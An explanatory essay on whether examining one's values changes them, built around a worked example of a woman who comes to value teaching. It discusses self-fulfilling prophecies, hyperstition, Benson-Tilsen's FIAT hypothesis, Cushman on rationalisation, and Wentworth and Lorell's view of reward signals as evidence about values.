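# How trying to understand one's values can change them

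## What does it mean for an inquiry into values to change them?

An inquiry into values is an attempt to work out what someone cares about. People mostly examine their own values, by looking back over what they have done, noticing a pattern and naming it. The inquiry can change the values it is meant to describe. Suppose a woman notices that she often stays late at the office to help colleagues with their problems. She wonders why and concludes that she values teaching, so she volunteers to take on two trainees. A year later, she cares about teaching much more than she did when she first asked herself the question.

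Her conclusion describes her well now, partly because she reached it, so it is harder to say whether it described her well that evening.

### Four things that may have changed

A value is something a person or system cares about for its own sake and that guides their choices across many situations. "She values teaching more than she used to" is therefore a fairly strong claim, and other changes are easy to mistake for a change in values.

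An inquiry into values most obviously changes what a person believes about herself. A self-description is a claim that someone accepts about what she values, and she can gain or correct one without any change in what she cares about. For example, she might discover that she has loved teaching since school but never noticed.

Her beliefs about the world may also have changed. She might discover that trainees learn faster than she feared, or that a good one takes over some of her work by spring. Either would give her a reason to spend more time on training, even if she has only ever cared about finishing projects.

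She also ranks particular options, and such a ranking is a preference. On a given Thursday she would now rather sit with a trainee than polish her own slides, though last year she would have chosen the slides. Her preference may reflect a value, but it may also reflect her beliefs about the options or the way her manager put the question.

Only a change in what she cares about for its own sake is a change of values in the full sense. One way to look for such a change is to imagine that training people brought her no credit, saved her no time, and never came to her manager's attention. Would she still want to do it? Would she be sorry to hear that a former trainee, now at another firm, had given up the trade? If the answers are yes today and would have been no a year ago, her values have changed.

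Outsiders can rarely observe a change in someone's values directly. They have to infer it from what people say about themselves and what they choose. If volunteers rank two jobs differently after answering questions about them, the experimenter has found a change in preference, but needs more evidence to show that the volunteers' values changed.

### Measuring something that moves

The ground truth of an inference is the fact that the inference must match to be correct. When someone measures a table, the ground truth is the table's length. If the table is 180 centimetres long and she misreads the tape as 183, her mistake does not change the length. She will probably discover the mistake if she measures again, and she can keep measuring until the readings settle, confident that they are settling on the length the table had all along.

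When the woman estimates what she actually values, her estimate affects those values. If her guess on the first evening was too high and she then behaved as though it were right, a second estimate a year later may match it. Two matching measurements of a table are decent evidence that both are right, but her two matching estimates are much weaker evidence that the first was right, because the first helped produce the values that the second measures.

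Many ordinary measurements also change what they measure. A cold thermometer slightly cools a small glass of water, but it cools the water by the same amount whatever reading anyone takes, and a physicist can correct for that. In the teaching example, the change depends on the woman's answer, because she would have acted differently if she had reached a different one.

### Beliefs that make themselves true or false

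Sociologists have long studied this sort of loop between a belief and its object, mostly in groups of people. The standard account is Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which starts from a remark by an earlier sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton's example is an invented bank, set in 1932. The bank is sound and could quickly turn much of what it owns into cash, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue up to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms other depositors, and the bank collapses. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy because a false belief about the bank led people to act in a way that made the belief true.

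Merton contrasts this with a case like that of the table, in which astronomers predict the return of Halley's comet without influencing its orbit. He also saw that the loop misleads anyone inside it, because the person who spread the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right from the beginning. Similarly, the woman with the trainees can point to a year of happy teaching as proof that she had understood herself correctly, even though her view of herself may have become true only through that year of teaching.

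A belief can also be self-defeating, meaning that holding it helps to make it false. Merton mentioned one kind in a footnote, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the prophecy fails. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic on one road may send enough drivers elsewhere to leave it clear. Beliefs about one's own values can work the same way. Suppose the woman had concluded that she stays late because she badly wants her colleagues to admire her. She might find the thought so embarrassing that she came to care less about their admiration, and a month later the conclusion would no longer be accurate. In that case it would not be a fixed point, which is a self-description that is still accurate after the person has responded to accepting it.

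Michael Biggs's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2011) tightens Merton's definition by breaking the process into steps. Someone believes that a thing has a certain property, acts on that belief, and by acting causes the thing to have the property. The action must actually cause the change. If the woman merely remembers her year with the trainees more warmly because she now thinks of herself as a teacher, that is confirmation bias, and her values may not have changed.

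Biggs then adds a test, asking what would have followed from a different belief. Suppose the woman had decided that she stays late because she dislikes going home to an empty flat. If she would then have joined a choir, never taken on a trainee, and never come to care much about teaching, her actual belief made the difference. If she would have drifted into teaching anyway and come to love it, the belief was an early and accurate report.

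The same test can also detect a belief that is a rationalisation and has no effect. Merton had argued that white Americans denied Black Americans a decent education because they believed them to be intellectually inferior, and that the poor schooling then produced the low attainment which seemed to confirm the belief. Biggs doubts the first link. He suspects that the belief served to excuse hatred and fear, in which case changing the belief alone would not have brought better schools. The woman's case could have the same flaw. Perhaps her manager had already decided to give her trainees and she was always going to say yes, so that "I value teaching" was only a pleasant thing to tell herself.

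Evidence for the counterfactual is hard to find, but Merton offers some. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of unions and most other jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike. Merton reports that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. This is what one would expect if exclusion had been producing the behavior used to justify it.

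Nearly all these cases involve one party's belief about another. The case on Biggs's list closest to the teaching example is the placebo response, in which the belief is about the believer herself. A patient believes she has received a painkiller, and that belief eases her pain. Researchers can isolate the effect by giving some patients a real painkiller openly and others the same drug through a drip without their knowledge. The difference in pain between the groups is due to belief. It is hard to think of an equally clean design for values, because a person can't go through a year of teaching without knowing it.

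Biggs's account of the investment bubble suggests that a belief can be true only for a time. In the 1920s, Charles Ponzi promised Boston investors 50 per cent in 45 days, and early investors did receive high returns, paid out of later investors' money. The belief that the scheme paid well was true only while new investors kept arriving. A self-description could hold up temporarily in the same way. While the trainees are grateful and the manager is pleased, the woman may look and feel like someone who values teaching. If she loses interest in the month the praise stops, she had only a set of preferences that depended on the praise.

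Biggs's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is too narrow here, because it requires at least one of the people involved to misunderstand the process and take the belief for a plain report of the facts. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to do so, and they know that this is the reason, so Biggs does not count the convention. Beliefs about one's own values do not always involve such a mistake. The woman might know that calling herself a teacher will help to make her one, and do it partly for that reason. The broader term "self-fulfilling belief" means any belief that causes or constitutes the state of affairs that makes it true, so it covers her whether or not she understands the process.

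### Hyperstition

Online writers, especially those who discuss AI, often call such beliefs hyperstitions. The word combines "hyper" and "superstition" and comes from the circle around the philosopher Nick Land in the 1990s. Land belonged to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or Ccru, a group at the University of Warwick that mixed philosophy with cybernetics, science fiction, dance music and the occult. According to Simon Reynolds's *Renegade Academia* (1998), the university set up the group for the theorist Sadie Plant, and Land took over when she left in early 1997. The group said it began in October 1995.

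It is uncertain when the word "hyperstition" first appeared. Delphi Carstens (2013), in *Delphi Carstens Hyperstition Tedx*, traces a definition to a "Catacomic" of 1995. 0rphan Drift, the art collective that worked with the Ccru, gives a later date for what looks like the same publication, *Meshed Katacomic* (1999), a printed work with text by the Ccru. The word was in use by 1998 at the latest, since Iris Carver's *Cybergothic Hyperstition* (1998) describes a kind of fiction that nobody can call true or false "because it makes itself real".

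Land explained the idea more soberly in an interview with Carstens. He said that a superstition is merely a false belief, whereas a hyperstition helps bring about its own reality. His example was cyberspace, which began as a fictional idea and helped attract the investment that turned it into working technology. He denied that this makes the object a mere figment of "social construction", because he thought it was real as well as sensitive to what people suppose about it.

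The word has since lost most of its occult associations. *Hyperstitions*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, defines it simply as a self-fulfilling belief and quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's definition, "a belief which becomes true if people believe it's true". Alexander's examples are a tip to buy a cryptocurrency and, once again, a bank run. The entry distinguishes collective hyperstitions like these from personal ones such as "This pill will relieve my pain". "I value teaching" would be a personal one. Several posts filed under the entry in 2025 and 2026 discuss whether stories about misbehaving AI make such misbehaviour more likely when language models are trained on them.

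That last use is closer to Land's than to Alexander's, because a story can have an effect without anyone believing it. It therefore seems best to use "hyperstition" for any belief or story that helps to make itself true by being believed or spread. The forum also offers a formula, □P → P, which reads "if P is believed, then P is true". This is too broad as a definition, because it holds for every true belief, including the belief that Halley's comet will come back. To exclude the comet, we need Biggs's added condition that P would have turned out otherwise if people had believed otherwise.

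### A weak claim and a strong one

A self-description changes a value causally if accepting it brings about the change. For example, the woman's conclusion might lead her to take on trainees, and she might come to care about teaching by working with them. A self-description changes a value constitutively if accepting it is part of having the value, as it would be if being committed to teaching partly meant seeing oneself as committed to it.

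The idea that inquiry changes values can have a weak reading or a much stronger one. On the weak reading, inquiry sometimes shifts values that already existed. The woman was mildly fond of teaching, and her fondness grew when she examined it. There could still have been a definite fact, at every moment, about what she valued. Her first conclusion could have been an exaggeration when she reached it and true a year later.

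On the strong reading, the inquiry creates a value that did not exist before. Before she asked what she valued, she had been staying late, taking some pleasure in being useful, and perhaps feeling reluctant to go home, but none of this settled whether she valued teaching, company or being needed. Her answer picked one of these, and she came to value it by living by that answer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's FIAT hypothesis, that people impute goals to their past behaviour and then adopt them, is one proposal about how this could happen.

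Merton's definition does not fit the strong reading well. It requires the belief to be false at the outset, and it is unclear what "I value teaching" gets wrong if there was not yet anything for it to describe. Biggs meets the same difficulty in the case of police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. He thinks there may be no good answer to whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, so he applies his test instead: if the police had held off, the crowd would have gone home. He therefore calls such beliefs "false or arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality.

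The fallback works for his purposes, but it cannot establish the strong reading. Merton's bank passes the same test, since it would have survived without the rumour, yet there was a definite fact about its finances on the Tuesday. So even if we showed that the woman would have ended up with other values had she described herself differently, that would leave open whether she had a value to begin with. Anyone who holds the strong reading needs a separate argument about her state before she asked. The answer may also differ from one value to another, or lie in between. For example, she may always have cared vaguely about being of use to people, and the inquiry may have settled only that she would do this by teaching.

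## How could interpreting past behaviour create a value?

If the woman's inquiry created her love of teaching, some process must have led from a few late evenings at the office to a value she did not have before. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2022), who writes about minds and AI alignment, proposes such a process, which he calls the FIAT hypothesis. He begins with newborns, who have reflexes and appetites but no ambitions or principles, and asks where ambitions and principles come from. He suggests that people get many of their values by treating their past behaviour as the work of a coherent agent, working out what that agent was after, and then pursuing it themselves. FIAT stands for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos", where a telos is an end or purpose.

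He counts cravings and needs as values along with principles, so some of the goals people adopt in this way may be things they want only as a means to something else.

### From drives to goals

The process starts with behaviour that no goal produced. Pain makes a baby turn away, hunger makes it look for food, and newborns look at faces more than at scrambled faces. Because these drives push behaviour in particular directions, an onlooker could easily think the baby was following a plan.

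A person can interpret her own behaviour as an onlooker would, by asking what a coherent agent who behaved as she has would be trying to achieve. There may never have been such an agent, which is why Benson-Tilsen calls the goal fictitious. She then adopts this goal and pursues it more deliberately and effectively than her original drive ever led her to. Her new behaviour becomes part of what she interprets next time, so the goals she adopts early help produce the evidence for the goals she adopts later. She can also interpret what her parents or leaders do, and adopt the goals she attributes to them.

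Benson-Tilsen thinks this could explain how evolution gave people goals that it had no direct way to install. Genes can build a pain reflex, but it is hard to see how they could put the concept of death and an instruction to avoid it into a baby's brain. Children do, however, avoid pain, illness, getting lost and being left alone, and death resembles an extreme version of all of these. An agent who avoided these things on purpose would presumably want to avoid death too. On his account, children could acquire the fear of death by noticing this pattern in what they already avoid.

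### Two rounds at the office

By October, the woman has stayed late on eleven evenings. She likes company, dislikes seeing colleagues distressed, and enjoys being thanked, but none of this is a drive to teach. Looking back, she notices that she usually explained the problem, even though fixing it herself would have been quicker. Someone who did that on purpose would want people to learn. She concludes that she values teaching and takes on the two trainees. She now writes exercises for them on Sundays, lets them make minor mistakes, and stops rescuing colleagues who only want the answer.

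When she looks back again the following October, the behaviour she has to interpret now includes the Sunday exercises and a quarrel with her manager, who wanted the trainees to follow a script. "Teaching" now seems too broad a description of what she values, since the script would also have taught them something. Her behaviour this year looks like that of someone who wants people to think for themselves. She adopts that goal as well, and by spring she is applying to train as a schoolteacher. She would have done almost none of the things that support her second conclusion if she hadn't reached the first.

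But the original eleven evenings also fit an agent who wants approval, since people are grateful for a patient explanation. They also fit an agent who is avoiding going home, since a slow explanation takes up more of the evening than a quick fix.

If she had explained the eleven evenings as a way to win approval, she might have looked for work that senior people would see, noticed a year later how much of it she had taken on, and concluded that she wanted to run the department. If she had explained them as a way to avoid her flat, she might have found a flatmate, noticed how much trouble she took over their dinners, and concluded that she wanted a family. After five years, she would be a very different person depending on which of the three explanations she had chosen.

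### Inverse reinforcement learning on oneself

Benson-Tilsen compares this process with inverse reinforcement learning, a machine learning technique. In reinforcement learning, a programmer usually specifies a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. For example, a program might infer from records of taxi journeys that drivers will accept an extra five minutes on the road to avoid a toll.

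He suggests that people do this to themselves. They construct a reward function that would explain their past behaviour if they had been trained on it, and then they train themselves on it. The taxi drivers, by contrast, go on driving as before whatever the program infers.

The difficulty with the three readings shows up clearly if we write the inference using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

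The probability of a goal given the behaviour is proportional to how likely the behaviour would be under that goal, multiplied by how probable the goal seemed beforehand. Suppose the woman initially gives teaching a probability of 0.5, approval 0.3 and avoiding home 0.2. If the eleven evenings are equally likely under all three goals, reviewing them leaves these probabilities unchanged.

She now acts on the answer that she wants to teach. Suppose a year of devoted work with trainees has a probability of 0.4 if she wants to teach and 0.1 on either of the other readings. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 0.20, 0.03 and 0.02, so the probability that she wants to teach rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But the year is weak evidence for that belief because the belief produced it, as with the ruin of Merton's bank. A year spent acting on the approval reading could have raised that reading's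 probability in the same way.

A reward function that gives every outcome zero also fits the eleven evenings, because it scores every way of spending an evening the same. Benson-Tilsen suggests that nihilism might be an acknowledged failure of the FIAT process. Someone who looked over her life and accepted the zero function would seem to be an example.

One commenter on the essay described the obvious version of FIAT as running inverse reinforcement learning on one's past actions and then mostly planning according to the result, except where built-in reflexes override it. Benson-Tilsen replied that a person could correct some of her incoherence, fill the gaps with adopted goals and leave the rest of her behaviour as it was. For example, the woman can take up teaching without changing her habit of biting her nails.

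The same commenter traced an earlier form of the idea to the book *On Intelligence*, in which the cortex predicts a person's behaviour and the prediction then guides what she does. The commenter worried that such a system would only learn to predict its original reflexes, so adults would keep acting as they did when they were babies. In FIAT, the person can avoid this by asking what a more coherent agent would want and then trying to behave more like that agent.

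### A useful fiction

The psychologist Fiery Cushman published a similar account, *Rationalization is rational* (2020), two years before the FIAT essay. On his account, a person who rationalises has already acted, then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopts them. Cushman holds that this changes the desires themselves, whereas in Daryl Bem's self-perception theory people only infer their desires from what they do.

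Cushman argues that evolution favoured rationalisation because much behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which contain useful information that reasoning lacks. When an infant crawls to a high edge and pulls back, it acts on instinct, with no belief about heights. By rationalising what it did, it can come to believe that heights are dangerous, or to want to stay away from them. This belief or desire is not why the infant pulled back, but the infant is better off for having it, so Cushman calls rationalisation a "useful fiction".

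Some of his examples produce a new belief but no new value. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women from eating certain seafood, most of it toxic. A mother who has obeyed the taboo and wonders why she did might conclude that the seafood is dangerous, and then keep it away from her baby and sick relatives. She already cared about her family's health and has only learned that the seafood could harm them.

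Cushman's defence also works only if the behaviour was a good guide. He imagines someone who wants cookies, believes they are in the kitchen, and walks into the living room. If she rationalises this by deciding that she never wanted cookies, she has copied a mistake in her behaviour into her desires. Natural selection has had a long time to test the instinct to pull back from an edge, but the woman's late evenings may owe more to a dull flat and a badly planned project. It is much less clear that they are a good guide to how she should live.

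### Money and snakes

Most people want money and power for what they can get with them. Benson-Tilsen suggests that someone who wants them for their own sake may have watched herself pursuing them and concluded that they were her goal. This would be a new value, since something she once wanted as a means has become an end. He adds that there are probably many other explanations. For example, trauma might leave a person grabbing at power without any real goal.

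The fear of snakes is harder for him to explain. He notes that babies take a special interest in snakes and spiders but do not clearly fear them, citing *Fear in Infancy* (LoBue and Adolph, 2019), a review that disputes the traditional view that these animals are among infants' earliest fears. Yet perhaps 40 per cent of adults say they are afraid of snakes. On the FIAT account, an inborn bias makes a child pay attention to snakes. She interprets her attention as a sign that snakes are important to her, and guesses that they are important because they are dangerous.

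Benson-Tilsen points out that the same attention would fit other conclusions. The child could just as well decide that snakes are good to eat. By the same reasoning, babies, who are fascinated by faces, could grow up to think of faces as threats. Benson-Tilsen asks, "What would the FIAT hypothesis not 'explain'?" He also describes "snakes and spiders are dangerous" as a value, though it looks more like a belief, and someone who holds it may care only about not being bitten.

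Perhaps no interpretation takes place at all. *Itsy Bitsy Spider…* tested whether babies' pupils widen at the sight of snakes and spiders, and found increased arousal. The paper argues that such a result would support an evolved mechanism behind these fears. But arousal is not quite fear, and a defender of FIAT could say that the study measured only the inborn interest with which the story starts. The study also reports that more than a third of children and adults strongly dislike these animals, and that between 1 and 5 per cent have a clinical fear of them. If babies in general are interested in these animals but only some grow up to dislike them, the interest alone does not determine how a child will interpret it.

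The commenter who mentioned *On Intelligence* also tried to find a prediction that could fail. A test would require a person pursuing a complicated goal that she could not have inferred from her own past, such as someone courting for the first time. But she might be copying other people, so a better case would be behaviour she had never seen in anyone else. The commenter suggested homosexual sex in the nineteenth century, and Christopher Thomas Knight, who went to live in the woods.

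Benson-Tilsen thought FIAT might explain even a first courtship. Someone feels good around another person, seeks them out, tries to keep their interest, and gradually comes to see herself as wanting to be with them. He admitted that this was a poor explanation as it stood, because it did not account for why people don't fall in love with everyone they do a favour for. He also accepted that cases like first courtships could count against the hypothesis, particularly where people also faced pressure not to behave that way.

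### Other explanations of the same behaviour

People sometimes pretend to hold a value to make a good impression. If the woman is only signalling, she works hard with the trainees to look generous. Benson-Tilsen proposes testing this by looking at what people do when nobody is watching. FIAT strongly predicts that she will still behave like someone who values teaching, whereas signalling predicts this only weakly. Suppose a trainee hands in a page of practice work that the woman could throw away without anyone knowing, and she spends an hour working out where his reasoning went wrong. This makes signalling less likely but doesn't rule it out, because she may worry that someone will find out, or she may keep up the act in private so that it stays convincing in public.

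The test does much less to separate FIAT from the other possibilities, because someone who wants to avoid going home might also spend an hour alone with a page of practice work.

She might also be imitating someone, perhaps the senior colleague who trained her. Benson-Tilsen observes that copying alone would not produce new behaviour aimed at the same end. One test would be to give her a trainee who learns nothing from her usual exercises. If she invents another way to teach him, she probably has a goal of her own. Imitation and FIAT can also work together, as when an apprentice copies a master's movements for years, then asks what they are for and adopts that purpose as his own.

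People who have put a lot into a failing project often put in more, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. On the FIAT account, they take what they have already invested as a sign that the project matters to them. A simpler explanation is that people have a bias towards finishing what they started, which saves them from constantly taking things up and dropping them. Benson-Tilsen thinks both may be true, because evolution could have built that narrow bias precisely for its FIAT-like effects. This is reasonable, but it makes FIAT harder to refute, since evidence for the simpler bias would also fit FIAT.

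When interpreting past behaviour seems to create a goal, the hardest alternative to rule out is that the person already had the goal and has only made it explicit. Suppose someone realises that she keeps noticing birds, tells herself that birds may be important to her, and begins to study them. She may have adopted a goal because it would make sense of her noticing, or some part of her may already have wanted something to do with birds, and she is now cooperating with it. Benson-Tilsen offers both descriptions and leaves open how a fictitious goal would differ from a real one that a person held tacitly or pursued badly. Watching her in private or giving her an unfamiliar bird would not settle the question, because she cares about birds now under both descriptions, which differ only in what she wanted before.

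### What picks the interpretation?

Benson-Tilsen concedes that he has left much of the process unspecified. He quotes Sam Eisenstat, with whom he had discussed the idea, as saying that "interpretation needs a criterion". His account does supply one constraint: the person's past behaviour must make sense as a less capable attempt at the goal she adopts. This rules out a wish to be left alone as the woman's reason for staying late, but it allows a wish to teach, to win approval or to avoid going home.

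Cushman recognises that many different beliefs and desires could explain the same behaviour. Someone who instinctively recoils from snakes could explain this by supposing that they bite, breathe fire or shoot crossbows. She could also adopt a desire to avoid everything long and straight. Cushman thinks she should weigh these explanations by how plausible they already were given her other beliefs. She knows that animals can't use crossbows and that many long, straight things are harmless, so those explanations should count for less.

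This works well for beliefs about snakes, because there is a fact about what snakes do and she already knows something about animals. It is less clear what would make "I value teaching" plausible beforehand if she did not yet value anything so definite. She could go by what people like her usually want, but then people would tend to acquire whatever values their neighbours expected of them. She could ask which goal would be most useful to her, but she would need other values to judge usefulness.

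Another commenter sees FIAT as a special case of how people ordinarily explain things. In the commenter's example, someone finds it natural to move from "you should not do this to me" to "I should not do this to you". They notice the habit, turn it into a principle, and trust the principle more when it explains other things they already believed, such as that lying and stealing are wrong. By this standard, the woman should choose the reading that explains the most about her. That might well be approval, which could also explain her careful emails and expensive shoes, but she chose teaching.

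Perhaps she would rather be a teacher than someone who craves admiration. In that case, she chose the interpretation because of a preference she already had, and it did not create her value from nothing. Or perhaps a colleague happened to tell her that week that she would make a good teacher, and she would have a different life if he had said she was good company. The FIAT hypothesis is compatible with both explanations. It describes how an interpretation could become a value once she has chosen it, but most of the difference between her three possible lives comes from which interpretation she chooses.

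### A voice for singing

Benson-Tilsen returned to the idea in *Ah Motiva 2* (2025), which treats FIAT as one example of something more general. He defines a metavalue as a value that creates, destroys or modifies other values. Someone who wants her country to settle new questions in parliament has a metavalue, because this wish commits her to caring about what the debates produce without favouring any particular law. A metavalue is self-interpretive if it works by interpreting the mind that has it, treating that mind's feelings or abilities as expressions of something underlying them.

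In his example, a person concludes that God gave her a voice so that she could sing. Until then she had used it for speaking. She now thinks of it as a musical instrument, an aspect of her voice she had never considered separately, and she comes to value singing. Her voice hasn't changed, and it could always carry a tune, but now it is *for* singing. Such a value is partly found and partly made. That may also be the best description of the woman's love of teaching, since she really had been explaining things to people all autumn.

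On this account, FIAT is a metavalue by which a person interprets parts of their mind as the strivings of a stronger mind. A half-formed habit looks like a failed or early attempt at some larger pursuit, which the person then adopts. The things interpreted now explicitly include abilities and instincts as well as past behaviour.

The 2025 essay also helps to explain how adopting a goal could amount to caring about it, even though many resolutions come to nothing. Benson-Tilsen argues that a human value is spread across much of the mind. Caring about a friend consists partly in noticing her in the street more readily than an acquaintance, and partly in having skills that work best in her company. These habits can revive a friendship that has begun to fade. Similarly, the woman's conclusion is much more than a resolution if it has changed her attention and habits. After a year with the trainees,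 she may spot a puzzled face across a meeting sooner than she used to, and find herself collecting good explanations.

Different metavalues would lead to different interpretations of the same mind. Benson-Tilsen, who is partly interested in how human operators could determine an AI's effects, describes a "corrigible" AI, meaning one that accepts correction. It would see its own goals and plans as the results of a flawed attempt to build it, and so as possible mistakes that its makers might need to fix. Under FIAT, by contrast, a person builds on whatever she finds in herself.

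A metavalue therefore supplies part of the criterion that Eisenstat asked for, but the person must have got the metavalue from somewhere, and it may still allow several interpretations. The 2022 essay also describes a person who concludes that she is supposed to speak out because God or evolution gave her a voice. Two women with the same voice could interpret it in the same way, yet one could become a singer and the other a campaigner.

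## Is there a fact about values that the inquiry could get wrong?

The woman's eleven late evenings fitted three goals equally well, so her behaviour alone could not have shown her that she had picked the wrong one. But she also knew how the evenings felt. Perhaps she enjoyed seeing a colleague finally understand the problem but felt little when he thanked her. The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) that people treat feelings like these as evidence about their values. If so, she could be wrong about her values much as she could be wrong about the date of a meeting.

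### Reward as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell start by noting that people say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that they chased something for years because of a social script. Someone who says this is admitting that she used to have a false belief about herself, not just that one urge has replaced another.

Facts about how the world is do not settle how anyone wants it to be, so it is hard to see what could correct a belief about one's own values. Wentworth and Lorell think the evidence comes from the reward signal, the brain's internal response marking an experience as good or bad. They treat this signal, like what people say they prefer and what they choose, as fallible evidence of a person's values rather than as the values themselves.

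Their example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The diner enjoys them and concludes that they are good. When someone tells her they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Someone else then tells her they are very healthy. She already believes she values health, so she raises her estimate again without feeling anything new. Finally, she reflects that she would feel disgust at putting any insect in her mouth, so her disgust is weak evidence about what she values. She partly restores her original opinion, though she may still feel a bit sick.

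The last step is what statisticians call explaining away. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it rained last night and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that the sprinkler ran, and that either would wet the pavement. If you find the pavement wet, you should raise the probability of rain to about 46 per cent. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, you should lower it back to 30 per cent. In the diner's reasoning, her built-in aversion to insects plays the same role as the sprinkler.

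All this could be true of someone who had no values to discover. In reply to a commenter, the authors imagined a program hard-wired to believe that it lives in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off. Its input actually comes from a webcam, so it would estimate the positions of patterns that were not there. People might be making a similar mistake when they try to learn about their values.

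### Harry Potter and the squirgle

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell explain what such beliefs could be about. They imagine a television showing an object called a squirgle. The video is computer-generated, and no squirgle exists. Yet a viewer can predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there in a minute, and can discover a scratch she had missed. Similarly, Harry Potter does not exist, but readers can learn things about him and get things about him wrong.

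The squirgle counts as a thing because describing one object from many angles takes far less information than describing every image in the video separately. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person's values are likewise real to the extent that a consistent valuation would compactly describe the reward signals in her brain. She sees her values only through those signals, as a viewer sees the squirgle only through the screen.

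They accept that this empirical claim could be false. If the woman's enjoyment before she asked about her values was so erratic that no valuation would shorten a description of it, she had no values of this kind for her inquiry to find. The strong reading, on which inquiry creates a value, would then be right about her. But if she reliably enjoyed other people's progress and little else, "I want their approval" would have been a mistake on the first evening.

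The pattern must be in a person's rewards, whereas the FIAT hypothesis starts from her past behaviour. One commenter took values to be after-the-fact explanations of behaviour. An author replied that this was not the claim, and that values are already involved when people decide what to do. Another commenter suggested that evolution was the author of human values, just as Harry Potter had an author. The reply was that the Harry in J. K. Rowling's head can differ from the Harry in the books. Similarly, a person's values are the ones her reward signals display, whatever evolution "intended".

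### Telling changed values from changed beliefs

If the squirgle gradually turns into a different squirgle, the best description of the video includes two objects, one earlier and one later. If the viewer notices a feathery patch for the first time but can find it in the earlier images too, only her beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell apply this test to values. Ageing and pregnancy alter a person's rewards over a long period, and they count this as a change of values. But if someone who thought he wanted power finds that he hates the idea of stepping on others to get it, and he would always have felt that way, he has only corrected a belief about his values.

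They give no numbers, but an invented example shows how the test could work. Suppose the woman notes after each of 100 sessions with her trainees whether she enjoyed it. She writes "yes" after 45 of the first 50 sessions and 5 of the last 50.

The length of a description is measured in bits, and an efficient code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. One description of her record is that she enjoys sessions at a constant rate. She enjoyed 50 out of 100, so each answer has a probability of one half and takes 1 bit. The whole record therefore takes 100 bits, which is no shorter than writing out every answer.

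The other way is to say that she enjoyed 90 per cent of sessions at first and 10 per cent later. Each of the 90 answers that fit this pattern then takes about 0.15 bits to record, and each of the 10 exceptions takes about 3.3, or about 47 bits in all. Stating the change takes roughly 10 more, about 7 for where in the 100 sessions it happened and about 3 for the second rate. The total is about 57 bits, well below 100, so the test supports a change of values.

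If she had enjoyed 27 of the first 50 sessions and 23 of the last 50, using two rates would save less than 1 bit and still take about 10 extra bits, so the better description would be that she was lukewarm throughout. If she had called teaching her passion in the spring and thought it merely tolerable by the autumn, only her beliefs about her values would have changed.

The result also depends on what else the record contains. One commenter described rats that find salt unpleasant until they are starved of it, and then find it rewarding. The commenter preferred to say that the rats had valued homeostasis, a stable internal state, all along. The reply accepted this, provided that a single valuation compresses the rewards best. The woman's 100 answers might have a similar explanation. Suppose her trainees learned during the first 50 sessions and then stopped because her manager made them follow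 a script. "She enjoys seeing people learn" would then explain both halves of the record without supposing that her values had changed.

Even when the test detects a change, it cannot show what caused it. Suppose that after the fiftieth session the woman asked herself whether she valued teaching and decided that she did not. Her conclusion might have spoiled her enjoyment. But her 100 answers would be the same if pregnancy or growing tired of the job had caused the change, and the same two rates would describe them in the same 57 bits. She may also have asked the question because she could feel her enjoyment slipping. Only Biggs's test, which depends on what would have followed from a different belief, could show whether the inquiry made the difference.

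Ageing and pregnancy are also unusually easy cases, because they change a person's values without anyone persuading her. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* was more worried about social influence. A child whose friends have a puritan work ethic may come to feel good about doing her duty, when with other parents she would have learned to enjoy puzzles. Someone who moves to a new community may have adopted its politics a few years later. Or a person may hear subtly bad arguments, start rehearsing statements about her goals, and begin to get rewards based on a falsehood. The commenter thought this last case was mainly a failure of ordinary reasoning, but the person's false description of herself also changes the evidence that ought to correct it.

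### Wine and ant larvae

One commenter found the idea of learning about one's values strange. In his view, if something he expects to love disappoints him, he has learned about that thing and not about his values. If he stops caring about something he used to value, his values have changed. He compared this to wine maturing in a barrel, which changes rather than turning into what it always was. If he ate escamoles for the first time and liked them, he thought it would make no sense to ask whether he had always liked them.

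Wentworth and Lorell's test allows for values that change, so the objection does not refute their account, but it does show a weakness in the comparison with television. The viewer who notices a feathery patch can check the earlier images, but a person who has never eaten escamoles has no earlier reward signals from eating them. Likewise, the man who wanted power may never have had a chance to step on anyone, so the claim that he would always have hated it is about signals his brain never produced. Another commenter noticed this difficulty and linked it to the general problem of what makes any statement about a merely possible situation true.

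Another commenter tried to answer the point about wine by splitting the question in two. Before the first taste, the man doesn't value escamoles in particular. But he does have some way of forming new likes and dislikes, and in most normal circumstances it might have led him to like escamoles if he ever ate them. If so, that is a fact about himself he could discover. By the same standard, the woman had something to discover if almost any year with trainees would have led her to love teaching.

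### Which signals are mistakes?

If the left half of the television turned solid blue, a viewer would assume that the set had broken, not that half the squirgle had become a blue square. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person should treat a drug rush the same way. Drugs are well known to interfere with the reward signal, so the rush is poor evidence about what she values.

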